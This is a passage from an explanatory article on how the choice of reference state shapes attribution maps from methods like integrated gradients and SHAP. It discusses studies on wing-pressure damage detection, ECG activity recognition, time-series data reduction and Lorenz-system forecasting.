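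They also warn against comparing two attribution methods that use different references, because the references alone may make the maps differ. This matters for studies such as *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026), which applied five methods to a model that detects depression from brain activity. Most of the methods agreed substantially, but a version of SHAP gave a distinct pattern. Only a comparison with matched references could show how much of that difference is due to the method.

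### Pressure sensors on a damaged structure

Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, mounted a wing section on a flexible beam in a wind tunnel to represent a wind turbine blade. They sawed into the beam in steps, up to half its width. The six classes were the intact beam, the intact beam with an extra weight, and the beam at each depth of cut. Thirty-seven sensors recorded the air pressure on the wing 100 times a second. Separate networks, trained for two angles between wing and wind, classified 1.5-second windows of these recordings. They classified 91.6 per cent of test windows correctly at 0 degrees and 89.2 per cent at 8 degrees.

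They explained the networks with integrated gradients from three references. They also gave the networks the reference versions of the test windows to classify, and trained new networks on the two kinds that still contained information:

| Reference | What it removes | Original networks, per cent correct at 0° and 8° | New networks, per cent correct at 0° and 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient pressure (all zeros) | Everything | 16.7, 16.7 | none |
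| Variations only | Each sensor's average level | 16.7, 16.7 | 47.4, 34.8 |
| Averages only | Each sensor's changes over time | 50.4, 62.0 | 86.5, 83.7 |

The maps from the first two references looked alike. Most of the attribution went to sensors near the wing's front edge, and at 0 degrees it came in bursts. With the averages as the reference, the scores were much smaller, covered more sensors and fluctuated from one time step to the next. Franz and colleagues thought the reference caused these fluctuations, because a physical process slow enough for the sensors to capture should last longer than one step.

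Much of this follows from the formula for integrated gradients, which includes the distance between the input and the reference as a factor. If the reference is the sensor's average, that distance is the variation over time, including any sensor noise. If the reference is the variation, the distance is the sensor's average level, which is constant throughout the window. If the reference is zero, the distance is the sum of the two. When the average levels are much larger than the variations, the zero and variation references give nearly equal distances, so similar maps are to be expected.

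Franz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on the sensors' levels relative to one another. The new networks show that the levels contain most of the information, but they are different models from the ones under study. Removing the variations from the original 0-degree network's input reduced its accuracy by 41 points. That network may use the variations more than their small scores suggest, or perfectly flat signals may be out-of-distribution for it.

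The program standardises every window before the network receives it. If it inserts the first reference's zeros after this step, as seems likely, they represent the window's average pressure rather than ambient pressure. The program must subtract one average for the whole window, because subtracting each sensor's own average would make every sensor's average zero and the third reference the same as the first. Suppose the pressure values in a window average −0.4 with a spread of 0.5. Ambient pressure, which is 0 before scaling, becomes 0.8, while a zero in the network's input stands for −0.4.

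An accuracy of 16.7 per cent doesn't show that this reference is neutral, either. The network receives the same zeros every time, so it always predicts the same class and is right for one class in six. It could still assign that class a probability near 1, for example that the beam is cut halfway through. The paper doesn't report the network's probabilities.

Franz and colleagues couldn't explain why front sensor 14 got strongly negative scores while its neighbours, 15 and 16, got mostly positive ones. Perhaps the network responds to the difference between neighbouring sensors. If the output is sensor 15 minus sensor 14 and the readings are 2.1 and 2.0, the attributions against a reference of all zeros are 2.1 and −2.0, although the output is only 0.1. If the reference is instead a recording of the intact beam in which both sensors read 2.0, the attributions are 0.1 and 0. An engineer would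 probably want the comparison with the intact beam, but none of the three references provides it.

### A resting heartbeat as the reference

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Each beat appears as a small bump (the P wave), a tall spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, explain a network that uses ECGs to recognise which of seven activities a person is doing, such as sitting, walking or running. The network was right 98.5 per cent of the time on data from 54 people.

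They reject zeros because no bodily state produces an all-zero trace. Their reference is a trace recorded while sitting, since cardiologists also judge an ECG by how it departs from a normal or resting one. But two recordings rarely start at the same point in a heartbeat, so a spike in one may line up with a flat stretch in the other. The program therefore shifts the resting trace $b$ by up to one heartbeat and keeps the shift $s$ that best matches the trace $t$ to be explained:

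$$s = \arg\max_{p}\ \Big|\sum_k t_k\, b_{k+p}\Big| .$$

Take a resting beat of 0, 1, 0, 5, 0, 2, in which the 1 is the P wave, the 5 the spike and the 2 the T wave. The trace to explain starts two samples later in the beat and has a taller T wave:

| | Values | Difference from the trace to explain | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace to explain | 0, 5, 0, 3, 0, 1 | | |
| Resting trace, unshifted | 0, 1, 0, 5, 0, 2 | 0, 4, 0, −2, 0, −1 | 22 |
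| Resting trace, shifted by two | 0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 32 |

After the shift, only the T wave can receive an attribution.

In the real data, the scores were highest around the P and T waves and low at the spike. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes those two waves more than the spike. However, the shift could produce much of the result by itself. The match depends mostly on the tallest values, so the program lines up the spikes. Where they coincide, the difference between the trace and the reference is small, which lowers the score whatever the gradient. The paper doesn't compare these maps with maps that use zeros or an unshifted trace as the reference.

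A single shift also can't correct for a difference in heart rate. If the heart beats twice as fast during running, half of its spikes fall between those of the resting trace. Spikes could then score highly because of the faster rate, even if their shape hasn't changed.

Still, this reference has an advantage over those in the pressure study. Sitting is one of the seven activities, so the network trained on sitting traces and usually classifies them correctly. An explanation of "walking" therefore compares walking with a known alternative, much as a second prompt provides one for a text generator. But the method explains little about why the network answered "sitting", because the network's output for that trace hardly differs from its output for the reference.

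### Zeros or an average recording

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, tested references by using the resulting attributions to decide which parts of a dataset to keep, then training three new classifiers on those parts. Their two attribution methods, feature ablation and sampled Shapley values, replace parts of a recording with values from the reference, which was either zeros or an average recording. To make the average recording, they averaged the training recordings within each class and then averaged the class averages, so that a rare class counted as much as a common one.

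The first experiments used two artificial datasets. One had 40 channels, each a slow wave. A program added two faster waves to a random pair of the 20 informative channels, and the label depended on the sum of the frequencies of the added waves. The other had one channel with 20,000 time points, of which the first 10,000 were informative.

| Method and background | Informative channels kept, of 20 | Accuracy on those channels | Informative time points kept, of 10,000 | Accuracy on those time points |
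|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, zeros | 4 | 0.586 | 6,000 | 0.801 |
| Ablation, average | 19 | 0.735 | 9,000 | 0.850 |
| Shapley, zeros | 2 | 0.555 | 3,000 | 0.608 |
| Shapley, average | 9 | 0.658 | 10,000 | 0.882 |

The average recording was clearly better here. If the slow waves are in step across recordings, averaging keeps them and cancels the faster ones, so a replaced channel looks like an ordinary channel with no added wave. Zeros remove the slow wave too. But none of the four selections included anything uninformative, so zeros didn't rank the wrong channels highest. Instead, the scores made the automatic cut-off stop too early.

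The advantage mostly disappeared on real data. On four datasets with many channels, the average recording raised mean accuracy from 0.666 to 0.692 with Shapley values but lowered it from 0.689 to 0.665 with ablation. On five datasets of long single-channel recordings, mostly of animal sounds, Serramazza and colleagues report that the average recording did much better. However, one classifier ran out of memory on the larger selections made with zeros, so a result is missing for each method. Over the 14 results available for both backgrounds, the means are 0.766 for the average and 0.765 for zeros with ablation, and 0.753 and 0.745 with Shapley values. These figures fit the paper's conclusion that the average recording is marginally better.

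An average recording also works only if the recordings are aligned in time. Averaging heart traces that start at different points in the beat would flatten the waves into a nearly constant signal.

### Which question, and whether the model can answer it

If choosing a reference means choosing a question, two correct maps of one prediction can disagree because they answer different questions. But every reference corresponds to some question, so almost any map can be defended this way. For the patient with a blood sugar of 0, an attribution of zero correctly answers "why does this output differ from the output for a record full of zeros?", but no doctor would ask that question.

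Users may not realise which reference state their attributions are measured from. Gradient times input has no setting for the reference and implicitly uses zero. In the Lorenz system's original units, the system never visits zero, but after standardising, zero is the mean state. A programmer who adds a standardising step therefore changes the reference state, even though the attribution method stays the same.

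Mamalakis and colleagues see less need for several references when the model is a classifier. They argue that the classes already define the alternatives, so a single reference should be enough if it is carefully chosen to carry no information and favour no class. The beam with six classes suggests otherwise. "Why damaged rather than intact?" and "why a cut of 50 per cent rather than 37.5?" are different questions, and neither can be answered directly with a reference that favours no class. *FRInGe* defines its reference by the model's predicted probabilities instead of by an input. This makes the output at the reference explicit, but an engineer would still need to know what kind of recording the reference represents.

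Even a clear question has a misleading answer if the model's output at the reference is wrong. The Lorenz equations make it possible to work out what that output should be. Over a long run, $x$ and $y$ average about 0 and $z$ about 23.5. From a state with $x = y = 0$, the first two numbers stay at 0 and $z$ shrinks, so after 0.25 time units it is

$$23.5\, e^{-\frac{8}{3} \times 0.25} \approx 12.1 .$$

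The state then continues straight towards zero. A path that keeps switching lobes can never have passed exactly through this point, so the network has to extrapolate slightly there. If it predicted 15 instead of 12.1, the attributions for every forecast of $z$ would add up to 2.9 less than they should, even though completeness would still hold. Higgs and colleagues don't report the network's forecast for the mean state, but the close match with the exact gradients suggests that it wasn't far off. Without equations, a user can check the network's output for the reference only if the reference is a recording with a known answer, such as one from an intact beam or a person sitting still.
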